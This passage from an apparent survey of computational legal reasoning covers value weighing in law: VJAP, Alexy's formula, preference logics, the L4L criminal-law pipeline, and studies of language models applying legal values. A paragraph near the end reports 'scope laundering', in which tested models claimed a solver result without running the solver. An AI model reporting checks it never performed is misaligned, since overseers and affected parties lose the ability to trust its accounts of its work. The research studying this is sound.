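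Grabmair used 121 cases, each with at least one factor on either side. The plaintiff won 74 of them. In one test, he predicted the outcome of each case using weights fitted to the other 120. In the other, he divided the cases into five groups and predicted the outcomes in each group using weights fitted to the other four.

| Method | Accuracy, leaving out one case | Accuracy, leaving out a fifth |
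|---|---|---|
| VJAP, citing only earlier precedents | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| VJAP, citing any precedent | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| VJAP without precedents | 71.1% | 71.5% |
| VJAP without trade-offs between issues | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Sum of the learned weights for each side | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree | 77.7% | 83.5% |
| IBP, an earlier legal program that Grabmair rebuilt | 81.0% | 72.5% |
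| Always predicting the plaintiff | 61.2% | 61.2% |

In the first test, the best version of VJAP predicted 102 of the 121 cases correctly. So did Naive Bayes, a standard statistical method that treats each factor as separate evidence and produces no legal arguments. A simple sum of learned weights, with no rules or precedents, predicted 97. Grabmair (2017), in *Predicting trade secret case outcomes using argument schemes*, calls VJAP competitive with common machine learning models on a limited dataset, which is fair. But if prediction were the only aim, getting five more cases right than the simple sum would hardly justify VJAP's added complexity. The better reason to use VJAP is that a lawyer can read its arguments and dispute them.

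Even those five cases are uncertain. Grabmair did not test the differences for statistical significance, because the collection is small and earlier researchers had chosen the cases by hand to cover the legal issues. He also used nine of the cases to guide his work on the program. The best version cites only earlier precedents but learns its weights from later cases too, so the tests don't show how well it would have predicted decisions at the time.

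Trade-offs between issues improve accuracy by about ten percentage points, and Grabmair concludes that courts do not decide the requirements of a rule in isolation. But the trade-offs raise a legal difficulty, because a rule that requires both value and secrecy seems to mean that a plaintiff who fails on secrecy should lose, however valuable the information. Grabmair answers that strength on one issue can lower the standard of proof on another. Courts do sometimes behave this way. In *Allen*, the plaintiff had taken no security measures but won, apparently because its unique product gave the defendant a competitive advantage. A designer who encodes this practice should still be able to name a court that has approved it.

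The weights are an even weaker basis for giving reasons. The 121 runs of the first test used almost identical sets of cases, yet the weight for how far a noncompetition agreement protects confidentiality fell almost anywhere between 0 and 1. If a court cited a weight of 0.3 for a plaintiff's agreement, that number would reflect little more than chance. Other weights were steadier, such as the one for waiving a property interest by taking no security measures, which was usually high.

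An earlier version of VJAP also gave each value an abstract weight, as Alexy's formula does. These weights made no noticeable difference to the predictions, and Grabmair removed them to keep the model simple. He insisted that this doesn't show abstract weights are irrelevant in law.

Some of VJAP's errors come from the way it describes cases. In *Franke*, the plaintiff had disclosed its information in negotiations, and others could get it from public sources or by reverse engineering. But the defendant had used deception, and it lost. VJAP regularly predicts that the defendant wins. Grabmair suspects that any weight high enough to correct this would cause errors elsewhere. The program also does not record *how* easily anyone could have obtained the information, and Bench-Capon and Atkinson's Wikipedia example depends on that.

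### Factors with magnitude

The Restatement refers to the "extent" of the plaintiff's security measures and the "ease or difficulty" of acquiring the information properly. Bench-Capon and Atkinson therefore let a factor be present to a degree between 0 and 1. Of the 26 factors in CATO, nine needed degrees, and the other 17 worked well enough as yes-or-no facts.

A court must eventually find for one party, so the program uses a threshold to convert a degree into a yes or no. If the threshold for reasonable efforts is 0.5, security measures rated 0.6 are adequate and measures rated 0.4 are not. Two judges may agree on how careless a company was but disagree about whether it was too careless to deserve protection. A yes-or-no factor merges these two questions and leaves both to the analyst who coded the case, although the court should decide them.

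In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's invented example, an American company makes a distinctive widget and keeps the drawings in an unlocked drawer. A visitor, left alone in the office, searches the desk and photographs the drawings. He later says that the widget was easy to reverse engineer and that he could have got the same information from a Chinese firm. The program starts with security measures at 0.6, ease of reverse engineering at 0.3 and availability elsewhere at 0.4. All the thresholds are 0.5, and legitimate and questionable means have equal weight. The plaintiff wins, but the lawyers have plenty left to argue about:

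| Argument | Change in the program | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese firm developed the product independently, so reverse engineering must be fairly easy | Ease of reverse engineering rises to 0.6 | Defendant |
| If it was that easy, he would not have needed to steal the drawings | The threshold rises to 0.8 | Plaintiff |
| The drawer was not even locked | Security measures fall to 0.4 | Defendant |
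| Inventors deserve more protection from people who search their desks | The threshold falls to 0.3 | Plaintiff |
| Business is business | The weight of legitimate means rises to 3 | Defendant |

Changing one number can reverse the result. This would be a defect if the program hid the number, but the program shows it, and each change corresponds to an argument a lawyer could make in court. With CATO's yes-or-no factors, a lawyer could only add or remove a factor or dispute a preference.

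The figures do not always need to be exact, because any value of 0.6 or more for reverse engineering has the same effect. Courts do not assign such numbers, but they do rank facts. Bench-Capon and Atkinson cite Justice Stevens's dissent in *California v. Carney*, where he argued that people expect much more privacy in a mobile home than in luggage. The majority disagreed with him about a mobile home in use as a vehicle. A program can represent both views by giving the same fact different magnitudes.

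Bench-Capon and Atkinson also counted how often their program needs values. It combines facts or findings at 37 points. At 23 of these, it only checks whether all, or at least one, of several conditions hold. Seven points use a threshold, four apply an exception based on a preference between values, and two apply an exception that follows from the meaning of words. Only one weighs two values against each other, where questionable means compete with the legitimate availability of the information. A designer may therefore have far fewer weights to defend than Alexy's formula or VJAP would suggest, at least in an area of law with well-developed rules.

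### Preferences that depend on the facts

A designer can also represent degree without numbers, by specifying the conditions under which one value outranks another. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2020), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, treat a legal rule as a conditional preference. If a pandemic breaks out and a voluntary shutdown fails, for example, then health security outweighs freedom of movement. In symbols:

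(E₁ ∧ E₂) ⇒ A is preferred to B

E₁ and E₂ are facts, and A and B can each be a single value or a combination of several.

The values come from Lomfeld's list for law. It has two pairs of opposites, freedom against security and utility against equality, and divides each of the four into two more specific principles:

| Basic value | Principles |
|---|---|
| Freedom | Individual choice, responsibility |
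| Security | Stability, reliance |
| Utility | Efficiency, individual gain |
| Equality | Fairness, equity |

Lomfeld derived the list of values by comparing legislation, cases and textbooks from different legal systems. The list does not rank the values, because their ranking depends on the facts of each case.

LogiKEy is a method for writing such theories in a form that a computer can check. Benzmüller and colleagues use the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. They define a logic of preferences within its general logic, then a small language for Lomfeld's values and rules, and then add the facts of particular cases, including disputes over wild animals. Automated provers search for a proof that the premises support a decision for one party. Other tools search for a counterexample, a situation in which all the premises are true but the conclusion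 is false.

The city could write its park rules in this style:

- If the patient may die and the path is clear, life is preferred to safety and quiet together.
- If the patient is stable and the path is crowded, safety is preferred to life.

With these rules and the facts of the concert, a prover could show that the city should prefer the children's safety. The proof guarantees that this conclusion follows from the premises, which is an unusually strict form of internal justification. It assumes that the path was crowded, that the council had the authority to adopt the rules, and that the formulas express what the council meant. In classical logic, anything can be proved from contradictory premises, so the designer should also check that all the premises can be true together.

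Neither rule covers a dying patient and a crowded path. A prover would find no proof either way, and the program could refer the case to an official. Alexy's formula would return a number for the same facts, and an official might not notice that nobody had ever considered such a case. With rules, however, the city needs one for every combination of circumstances that matters, and somebody still has to set the threshold for "crowded".

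### Several acceptable options

Most of the methods so far aim to identify one winner, but the law sometimes leaves the judge a choice. In child custody cases, statutes often require little more than that the judge serve the child's best interests. *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) models such decisions using the philosopher Chris Tucker's theory, in which a reason has two weights. Its justifying weight helps to make an option permissible, and its requiring weight helps to make the alternatives impermissible. For example, the prospect of severe burns can justify staying out of a burning building, but it does not make it impermissible to go in and save a child.

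The model compares every pair of options. Option a is permissible against option b if

justifying weight for a ≥ requiring weight for b

An option is permissible overall if it passes this test against every alternative.

Yu and colleagues give an example in which a child has a closer bond with the father, but the mother lives in a better school district. They give the bond a justifying weight of 7 and a requiring weight of 3, and the school district 6 and 2, numbers they call illustrative. Custody for the father is permissible because the bond's justifying weight of 7 is at least the school district's requiring weight of 2. Custody for the mother is also permissible, because 6 is at least 3.

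One parent then proposes shared custody because the parents cooperate. Cooperation has a justifying weight of 1, which is less than the requiring weight of either the bond or the school district, so shared custody is not permissible. Sole custody for either parent is still permissible, because the bond and the school district each have a justifying weight of 5 against shared custody, which is more than cooperation's requiring weight of 4. If cooperation had a justifying weight of 3, all three options would be permissible.

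To choose between the parents, Yu and colleagues subtract the requiring weight on the other side from each justifying weight. The father gets 7 − 2 = 5 and the mother gets 6 − 3 = 3, so the method selects the father. A program that advises a judge could reasonably omit this last step and only list the permissible options, because the statute leaves the choice among them to her.

### Incommensurability and false precision

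All of these methods except a plain ranking compare amounts of different values, which some lawyers think makes no sense. In a 1988 case about interstate commerce, Justice Scalia compared such balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". If values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit, then any number used to weigh life against quiet is made up.

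Alexy replies that a court compares how much each value matters under the constitution, which provides the common standard, rather than comparing the values in themselves. Defenders of balancing can add that judges have to decide anyway, and that some comparisons are easy. For example, hardly anyone would let a patient die to spare a sunbather ten seconds of siren noise.

These replies work for easy cases but are less convincing for close ones, since having to choose doesn't prove that one option was better. Suppose a judge thinks that neither parent has the better claim to custody. If the claims were exactly equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly better school near the mother's home, would settle the matter. Most judges would probably still find the case hard, which suggests that the claims are not equal but cannot be ranked precisely. Alexy's formula cannot represent this,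 because its stalemates are exact ties and the smallest change breaks them. Tucker's two weights can, since awarding custody to either parent remains permissible if the justifying weight for the mother rises from 6 to 6.5.

Another objection is that numbers look more precise than the judgements behind them. Giovanni Sartor answers that people can reason about quantities without numbers, and that legal balancing uses such non-numerical magnitudes. A judge can see that one option harms a value greatly while another benefits a competing value only slightly, and can reach a conclusion from this without measuring either. On this view, the figures in Alexy's formula model rough comparisons that judges already make, and a result is trustworthy only if it does not depend on the exact figures.

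Grabmair's formalism originally took a similar approach, describing effects on values in seven steps from "overwhelmingly promoted" to "overwhelmingly demoted". He switched to numbers for VJAP because he found no intuitive way to resolve conflicts between such labels, and because a program could not easily learn them from cases. For a designer, the main drawback of Sartor's approach is that a judge can weigh "greatly" against "slightly", but a program needs a rule for every such pair and more rules for combinations, such as two moderate harms against one great benefit.

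Verheij has studied how preferences relate to numbers. His method ranks whole cases, each of which combines circumstances with a decision. For example, "stable patient, crowded path, driver fined" might rank above "stable patient, crowded path, driver not fined". An argument from circumstances to a decision is presumptively valid if that decision appears in a top-ranked case among those with the same circumstances. New circumstances can change which cases rank highest, so the same values can support different decisions in different contexts.

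Any numbers in the right order represent such a ranking equally well. Three cases could have the values 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 7 and 1. A program may use either set to calculate which decision is preferred, but the second set does not mean that the best case is about fourteen times better than the next. Alexy's formula, however, depends on such ratios, which is why replacing 4 with 3 turned a stalemate into a win for the walkers. Anyone who uses it in a program therefore has to justify the distances between the steps as well as their order.

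A practical safeguard is to run the calculation with every degree that a reasonable judge might assign to each input. If the ambulance driver wins whether the danger to her patient was plausible or certain, the city can cancel the fine without deciding which it was. If the outcome changes, the program should report which input changes it and leave that input to a person with the authority to decide.

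### Choosing a method

| Method | When to use it | What someone with authority must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The higher value should win however little of it is at stake | The order of the values | A tiny gain can justify a huge loss |
| Threshold | A legal condition depends on whether a fact goes far enough | The cut-off, preferably from precedents on both sides of it | Nearly identical cases can have opposite outcomes |
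| Weights | The same trade-off recurs often, and many decisions show how courts resolve it | The scale, the weights and a range for each | The numbers may be arbitrary or unstable |
| Preference logic | The important situations are few enough to list, and the losing party needs reasons in words | The conditions for each preference | Unlisted situations have no answer |

A designer should start with the simplest method that gives acceptable results, since every extra number needs to be justified. Most systems will need a mixture of methods. Bench-Capon and Atkinson's program handles nearly everything with ordinary rules, exceptions and thresholds, and uses weights only for the one trade-off that these can't settle.

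The city has only one appeal decision about an ambulance, far too little to learn weights from, so conditional preferences suit it better. The council could define a crowded path as one where people would have to move for an ambulance to pass, and adopt preferences for the situations it has discussed. Cases that involve both a dying patient and a crowded path should go to an official until the council or a court decides how to handle them.

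## Joining language models to an explicit value structure

The city's program can apply its preferences only after someone has established that the patient was stable and the path was crowded. The city starts with an incident report, a dispatch log and an angry email from the driver. In the systems described so far, people mostly turned such texts into facts and factors by hand, which takes time and legal training. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* argues that language models can ease this old bottleneck.

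The obvious approach is to divide the work between a language model and an explicit value structure. The model reads the documents and proposes facts, factors and arguments. The structure, such as the council's list of preferences, holds the values and determines which argument wins. A language model may then write the letter giving the driver the result. With this arrangement, the city can switch to a newer model without rewriting its values, and the driver can dispute the ranking of life and safety without knowing how the model works. But the structure weighs only what the model passes to it, so if the model overlooks the line about children leaving a concert, the structure won't take the walkers' safety into account.

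### L4L, a pipeline for criminal cases

*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes L4L, a system that divides the work in this way for Chinese criminal law. The March 2026 version uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for every step that needs a language model.

The first step is to translate the criminal code into logical formulas. Every article follows one template, in which an actor performs an act under certain conditions, the law prohibits, requires or permits it, and a penalty follows. Each clause of an article adds its own condition and penalty range:

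(article i applies) ∧ (the condition of clause j holds) → the act is prohibited, with a penalty in range pᵢⱼ

Chen and colleagues run the formulas on real cases with known outcomes and repair them when the results are far off.

For a new case, L4L first separates the suspects, so that one person's intent is not attributed to another. It then gives the model the same narrative twice, once to maximise conviction and once to maximise acquittal. Each run returns a list of facts, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, and a ranked list of articles that might apply. The model converts both lists into constraints for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Z3 discards articles that the facts rule out, then finds which clauses of the remaining articles fit. If nothing fits, it returns the smallest set of constraints that contradict each other, and the model revises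 them. Finally, the model drafts a verdict, a sentence within the legal range and a written justification.

In the paper's example, Gong Qiang sells 10 grams of MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later surrenders to the police. The prosecution side describes him as an organiser, and the defence side describes him as an intermediary. A Supreme People's Court interpretation counts more than 20 grams of MDMA as a relatively large quantity, so the solver rules out the clauses for larger amounts and arrives at a prison term of up to three years. The final draft recommends about one year, which is close to the real sentence, while a model given only a prompt suggested two years.

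The narrative gives 10 grams, but both sides record 6.0. This may be a slip in the paper, and it doesn't affect the result because both figures are below 20. But it shows that opposing agents can expose a disagreement about the facts but not an error they share. If Gong had sold 24 grams and both sides had recorded 14, the solver would have reasoned validly from the wrong amount and applied the wrong clause.

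The solver's test is also weaker than the word "verified" suggests, because a clause passes if it is consistent with the facts, even if it does not follow from them. In the example, L4L checks clauses from the most severe to the least and stops at the first that passes. If nobody had recorded the weight of the drugs, several kilograms would be consistent with the facts, and the most severe clause could pass. L4L guards against such gaps with default values, for example that a suspect is at least 18. A default determines which side loses when evidence is missing. Criminal courts use the burden of proof to decide this, so each default needs legal backing, just as a ranking of values does.

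Chen and colleagues compared L4L with several language models on two collections of Chinese criminal cases, LeCaRDv2 and LEEC. They also altered facts in the case descriptions to test whether the predicted provisions changed correctly. The most informative comparison is with GPT-5.2 on its own. The F1 score combines the share of predicted provisions that are correct with the share of correct provisions that the system finds.

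| Test | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L |
|---|---|---|
| Specific offences, F1, LeCaRDv2 | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| Specific offences, F1, LEEC | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| General provisions, F1, LeCaRDv2 | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| General provisions, F1, LEEC | 39.1% | 45.5% |
| Average sentencing error, LeCaRDv2 | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |
| Correct provisions after a change of facts | 59.6% | 62.6% |

L4L is modestly better on every measure, and it reduces the average sentencing error by about two weeks. When Chen and colleagues removed the solver, the F1 score for specific offences fell to 61.0% and the sentencing error rose to 20.9 months, much worse than GPT-5.2 alone. They take this as proof that formal verification is necessary. L4L does need it, but partly to clean up noise that the rest of the pipeline introduces. The extra cost and time are small, at about eight US cents and under two minutes per case.

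General provisions are the weak point. They cover matters that case descriptions often leave implicit, such as intent, each person's part in the crime, and mitigating circumstances. They are also the provisions where a judge's values can most influence the decision.

L4L has no ranking of values, and most of the value choices in its cases happen outside the solver. Whether Gong was an organiser or an intermediary is partly a judgement about blame, but it enters the system as a fact. A language model assigns a number to phrases like "large amount". When several clauses fit, the solver lists them all, and later steps choose between them. The biggest choice is the length of the sentence, which the solver limits to three years and the language model sets at one year, given similar cases and judicial interpretations in its prompt. The trace doesn't show how much Gong's surrender affected the sentence,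 or why. A designer could move some of these choices into the explicit structure, for instance by adding a rule that surrender lowers the sentence by a stated fraction because it saves public effort, and citing a court decision to support the fraction. Chen and colleagues leave case law and deliberately vague provisions to future work.

### Cases that nobody has coded

L4L starts from statutes. When the values come from precedents, someone has to find the factors in every old case before a program can compare the cases. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this step in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* by leaving the precedents as plain text.

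They build on an existing method that treats each precedent as an argument. The program starts from a default outcome and ignores any precedent with a factor that the new case lacks. A precedent with a different outcome attacks the default, and a more specific precedent, which has all the same factors and at least one more, can attack that precedent in turn. Suppose a bank approves credit cards by default. It once rejected an applicant with a limited credit history, and once approved an applicant with a limited history and a low income who had been in the same job for years. The new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval would have defeated the rejection, but the program ignores it because it involves factors she doesn't have. The rejection therefore stands, and the program turns her down.

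In the new version, a separate language model agent holds the text of each precedent. Each agent receives the new case's factors and reports whether they cover its precedent and, if so, which of them occur in it. The program then applies the old method to the answers. An agent whose precedent is not relevant reveals nothing about it, which helps when the old files are confidential.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues tested this on invented credit card applications with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both now old models. A prediction counted as correct if it matched what the original method would conclude from perfectly coded cases. With GPT-4o and six factors in the new case, the new method was right in 24% or 46% of tests, depending on the default outcome, compared with 54% and 60% when all the cases were put into one prompt. With all ten possible factors, the new method was right in 98%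 and 96% of tests, and the best single prompt in 80%.

They conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows, but the figures have a simpler explanation. A new case with all ten factors covers every precedent, so an agent that always answers "yes" to the first question is always right. With six factors, only about one precedent in sixteen is relevant, and the agents still tended to say yes. The experiment therefore shows more about the agents' errors in reading than about the value of symbolic reasoning. An explicit structure would, however, prevent one fault seen with the single prompts, where the model sometimes decided by counting the factors on each side, even when instructed not to consider which side a factor favoured.

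Extraction of factors from relevant precedents was about 80% accurate. This offers limited reassurance, because the researchers had kept a description only if the same prompt, given the full list of factors, had already recovered its factors correctly. One missed factor can decide a case. In *Young v Hitchens*, a model that overlooked Hitchens's livelihood could reverse the result, and its trace would still look sound.

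Newer work looks for factors inside the models. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) generated almost 7,000 short passages that each express one of CATO's 26 trade secret factors, and recorded the internal activity of three small open models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B) as they processed the passages. A simple classifier using this activity detected each of the 26 factors almost perfectly in all three models. But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words did almost as well, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal concepts rather than their usual vocabulary.

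CATO has separate factors for information that someone *could* reverse engineer and information that the defendant actually did reverse engineer. In the smallest model, the best single internal features for the two factors have the same number, so they are probably the same feature. That feature may respond to any mention of reverse engineering and miss the legally relevant difference.

### Models that apply values on their own

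A simpler design gives the model the case and the relevant principles and lets it weigh them. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how far models agree when they do this. They adapted 56 rules from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, such as one that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B) judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of these, about universal equality and the benefit of humanity, this happened in more than 85%.

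The researchers then took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the models how to interpret them, testing twelve methods modelled on legal ones. These included a narrow reading that follows the text and a broad reading that follows the purpose. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. How much a method helped depended on the rule. Almost any method reduced disagreement about the rule on unsupported assumptions, but only a few reduced it for the rule on the benefit of humanity.

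These rules are vaguer than most statutes, and the five that the researchers selected left the most room for improvement. Five models can also agree on a reading that the courts have rejected. Even so, the experiment supports the simple precaution of specifying an interpretive approach in the prompt. All five models favoured broad readings by default, and a city that doesn't specify an approach accepts that tendency without having chosen it. In Australia, the prompt should tell the model to prefer the reading that serves the Act's purpose, because the law requires judges to do the same.

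Models can also lean towards one side of a value conflict. In *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo 17 bioethics disputes that reached the Italian Constitutional Court between 1975 and 2023, including disputes over assisted reproduction, same-sex parents and the end of life. They asked the model for its own position and measured how far its arguments were from those of the Court, the applicant who challenged the law, and the State, which usually defended it. On their scale, the average distance was about 0.2 from the applicant, 0.4 from the Court and 0.65 from the State.

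The model's answers stayed close to the applicant's position even in cases where the Court rejected the challenge. They also tended to support one value without weighing it against others. The answer on research using embryos, for example, left out the trade-off between protecting the embryos and advancing science. Bignotti and Camassa call this a progressive bias, which is plausible, but the prompts asked for a single definite stance, and the case descriptions included the constitutional question as the applicant had framed it. A model that tends to adopt the framing of a question would produce similar figures. The model also dates from April 2024, so the study is better evidence that this kind of failure can occur than of how current models behave.

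*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents LePhilBench, a test that covers much newer models. Three people with legal training read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and labelled each on fourteen questions of legal philosophy, such as whether the judge follows the text or the purpose of a law. The annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time, and the best models agreed with them about as often.

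In the harder task, each model had to apply a judge's philosophy to predict the judge's answer to a yes-or-no legal question. It received the facts of the case and the unnamed judge's profile on the fourteen dimensions, which it had compiled from the judge's earlier opinions. Every case had one majority opinion and one dissent with opposite answers, so a model without profiles would score exactly 50%.

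| Model | Overall accuracy with a profile | Accuracy on dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.2% | 53.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 68.5% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 67.0% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.0% | 35.8% |
| Average of all ten models | 61.7% | 40.6% |

The profiles raised the models' average accuracy on dissents from 9% to 41%. Without them, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they recalled how the real cases ended. With a dissenting judge's philosophy in the prompt, they still gave the majority's answer in about six cases out of ten. Part of the reason may be that fourteen averages don't determine a vote, and a lawyer with the same information might not do much better. Values in a prompt influence a model's answer without controlling it, so a city that writes "safety before quiet" in a prompt should not expect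 the model to follow it as a rule.

Procedural values vary too. In *Pro-Judice*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) assessed how models judge procedural fairness in Chinese and American criminal cases. The results depended on the country the cases came from and on the model's architecture and version. Updating a model could therefore change how a system treats a defendant's right to be heard, without anyone deciding that it should.

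### Failures where the two parts meet

A language model can still make up the law when it is joined to a sound value structure. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik-11B-v2.6 on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the judgment-writing part. Their faults included invented content and wrongly cited provisions. When other models graded the exam, their marks often differed from those of the official committee, so a second model is not a dependable check on the first.

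Translation errors are harder to notice. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026) tested five models on whether a statement follows from a clause in a confidentiality agreement. One clause, for example, says that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but strictly this follows only if the agreement states that purpose. The study compared three approaches: the model answered directly, it translated the texts into logic and judged the formulas itself, or it translated them and Z3 judged the formulas.

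| Model | Direct answer | Model judges the formulas | Z3 judges the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly, it wrongly found that the statement followed from the clause in 20.3% of all examples, typically because it added an assumption that the clause didn't contain. With Z3, the figure was 3.9%. The solver removes unsupported inferences, but it can't correct a bad translation. With two of the models, it scored below the 48% that comes from always giving the most common answer.

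Wang and colleagues also found a failure they call scope laundering in all five models. The prompt told the model to run the solver on the formulas and report the result. The model reported a solver-like result without running the solver, and that result contradicted Z3's on the same formulas. Anyone who read only the output would think a formal check had taken place. The city's own software should therefore run the solver and record its result, instead of asking the model to do so.

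Even when the solver runs, the final text may not follow its findings. In the published results for L4L, the written verdict follows the solver's findings in 94.6% of cases on LeCaRDv2 and 97.2% on LEEC, so about 5% and 3% of verdicts, respectively, depart from the reasoning that is supposed to support them.

In the park system, the main failures would look like this:

| Failure | How it shows | Check |
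|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing fact | The trace says the path was clear, but the report mentions a concert | Store the source sentence with each fact, and let the driver correct the list before the decision |
| Invented provision | The letter cites a section that doesn't exist or says something else | Look up every citation in the official text |
| Value hidden in a fact | "Crowded" becomes "clear" when the same report uses calmer words | Define the term in advance, then reword the report and run it again |
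| Letter that ignores the result | The preferences cancel the fine, but the letter upholds it | Compare the letter's outcome and reasons with the trace before sending it |

The hidden value is probably the most dangerous of these, because every later step can work correctly despite it. If a model describes a path as clear because it gives the patient more weight than the walkers, the council's preference for safety on crowded paths never applies. The council's definition of "crowded" leaves the model much less room to do this.

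### Would a strong model do better alone?

This formal machinery may seem to hold back a capable language model. A good model would probably identify the problem with the sprained ankle, which the city's first ranking didn't account for. The experiments partly support this view. GPT-5.2 alone came close to L4L, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated its own formulas more accurately than Z3 did. Models have improved since then, but hand-written preferences stay the same until somebody rewrites them.

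The argument is persuasive for finding the relevant facts or spotting a case that the drafters didn't foresee, but it is weaker for ranking the values. When the Italian Court and an applicant disagree about embryos, no test score can show which of them weighs the values better, and greater ability doesn't give a model the authority to settle the question. Fairness also doesn't seem to improve automatically as models advance. *LLMS ON TRIAL* tested 16 models on judicial fairness and found no significant effect of a model's size or release date, but more accurate predictions were associated with stronger bias.

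A city could still use the model's judgement by having the model assess each case separately from the written preferences and sending the case to an official whenever the two results differ. For the sprained ankle, the preferences would allow the ambulance through, but the model's assessment would be against it. The official could then decide the case and propose a new preference to the council, whose approval would go into the record with the others.

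## Producing an explanation and testing its faithfulness

A full trace is usually more than the losing party wants to read. An explanation includes only part of it, and a poor selection can mislead even if every sentence is true. In *Young v Hitchens*, the case of the two commercial fishermen, the deciding step is an assumption that no court had adopted, so an explanation that left it out could mislead.

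### Explaining the result in *Young*

Under the method of Bench-Capon and Sartor, a program's trace for *Young* would contain:

- Rule for Young: his livelihood (productivity).
- Rule for Hitchens: his own livelihood (productivity) and Young's lack of possession (less litigation).
- Precedent: *Keeble*, which ranks productivity and property together above less litigation.
- Value preference: productivity and less litigation together outrank productivity alone.
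- Assumption: a set of values outranks any set that contains only some of its members.

The value preference that settles the case comes from the assumption. *Keeble* does not affect the outcome, but Young will want to know why it didn't help him. A letter to him might read: "You were earning your living, but so was Hitchens, so productivity favours neither of you. You had not yet caught the fish, and a decision for him discourages lawsuits over animals that people have only chased. *Keeble* does not settle your case, because Keeble was on his own land, and no other precedent settles it either. We have assumed that serving two good purposes is better than serving only one of them."

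Without the last two sentences, the letter would still be true, but Young might think that precedent had decided against him. His lawyer would also miss the step easiest to challenge.

How much else an explanation should include depends on what the parties dispute. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe an argument that starts with the facts favouring one side, moves to precedents if those facts don't persuade, and then to values if the precedents don't settle the matter. Anyone who still disagrees is arguing about politics or morality, which precedent cannot resolve. An explanation can follow the same order and stop early, provided it includes the step that settled the case.

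### Why this result and not another

People who ask why something happened usually have another outcome in mind. A contrastive explanation tells them why one outcome occurred instead of the other. Young would probably ask why he lost when Keeble won. Lack of possession can't explain this, because neither man possessed the animals. The cases differ in that Keeble was on his own land and his opponent, as the analysts coded the case, was not earning a living.

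Young might then ask whether he would have won if he had been fishing in his own pond. His side would promote productivity and property, and Hitchens's side would promote productivity and less litigation. *Keeble* established that productivity and property together outrank less litigation alone, but not whether they outrank productivity and less litigation together. Neither set contains the other, so the assumption doesn't help. The two rules defeat each other, and the precedents leave the question open.

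Prakken's rule ignores the shared value and so compares property with less litigation. Of the four rankings that fit the hunting cases under that rule, three put property above less litigation and one puts it below. This doesn't give Young a 75 per cent chance of winning, since nobody has shown that the four rankings are equally likely. The program needs to be able to return "undecided", because otherwise it would have to use a preference that the cases don't establish.

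Contrastive questions can also expose gaps in the coding. If Young asks what would have happened if he had already possessed the fish, the program removes the factor for lack of possession. Only productivity remains, on both sides, so the result is a tie. A lawyer would expect Young to win easily. The program does not produce that result because none of its four factors favours a plaintiff who has possession, and none of the three cases required such a factor.

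### Examples, rules and arguments

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* compares several types of explanation. Applied to *Young*, the main ones would look like this:

| Type | Explanation for Young | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based | Post also lost in *Pierson* because he did not possess the fox | Young has to work out the principle himself |
| Rule-based | If the plaintiff lacks possession and the defendant is earning his living, the defendant wins | It gives no reason for the rule |
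| Argument-based | Your livelihood is a reason to find for you, but his livelihood answers it, and he can also appeal to less litigation | Someone has to identify the arguments and attacks correctly |

Examples suit common-law systems, where lawyers already argue from precedents. They can also show which facts affected the decision and which did not. If a driver is fined for running a red light, a counterfactual example shows that she would not have been fined if the light had been green. A semi-factual example shows that she would still have been fined even if the road had been empty.

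Rules are more direct, and some methods can extract them from a system whose workings nobody can read. One such method, LORE, uses changes in the system's inputs and outputs to derive a rule for the case at hand, along with rules for the changes that would reverse the result. The rule describes the system's behaviour near that case, so it can be a good approximation even if it isn't the basis of the system's decision. A program with explicit rules doesn't need this approximation.

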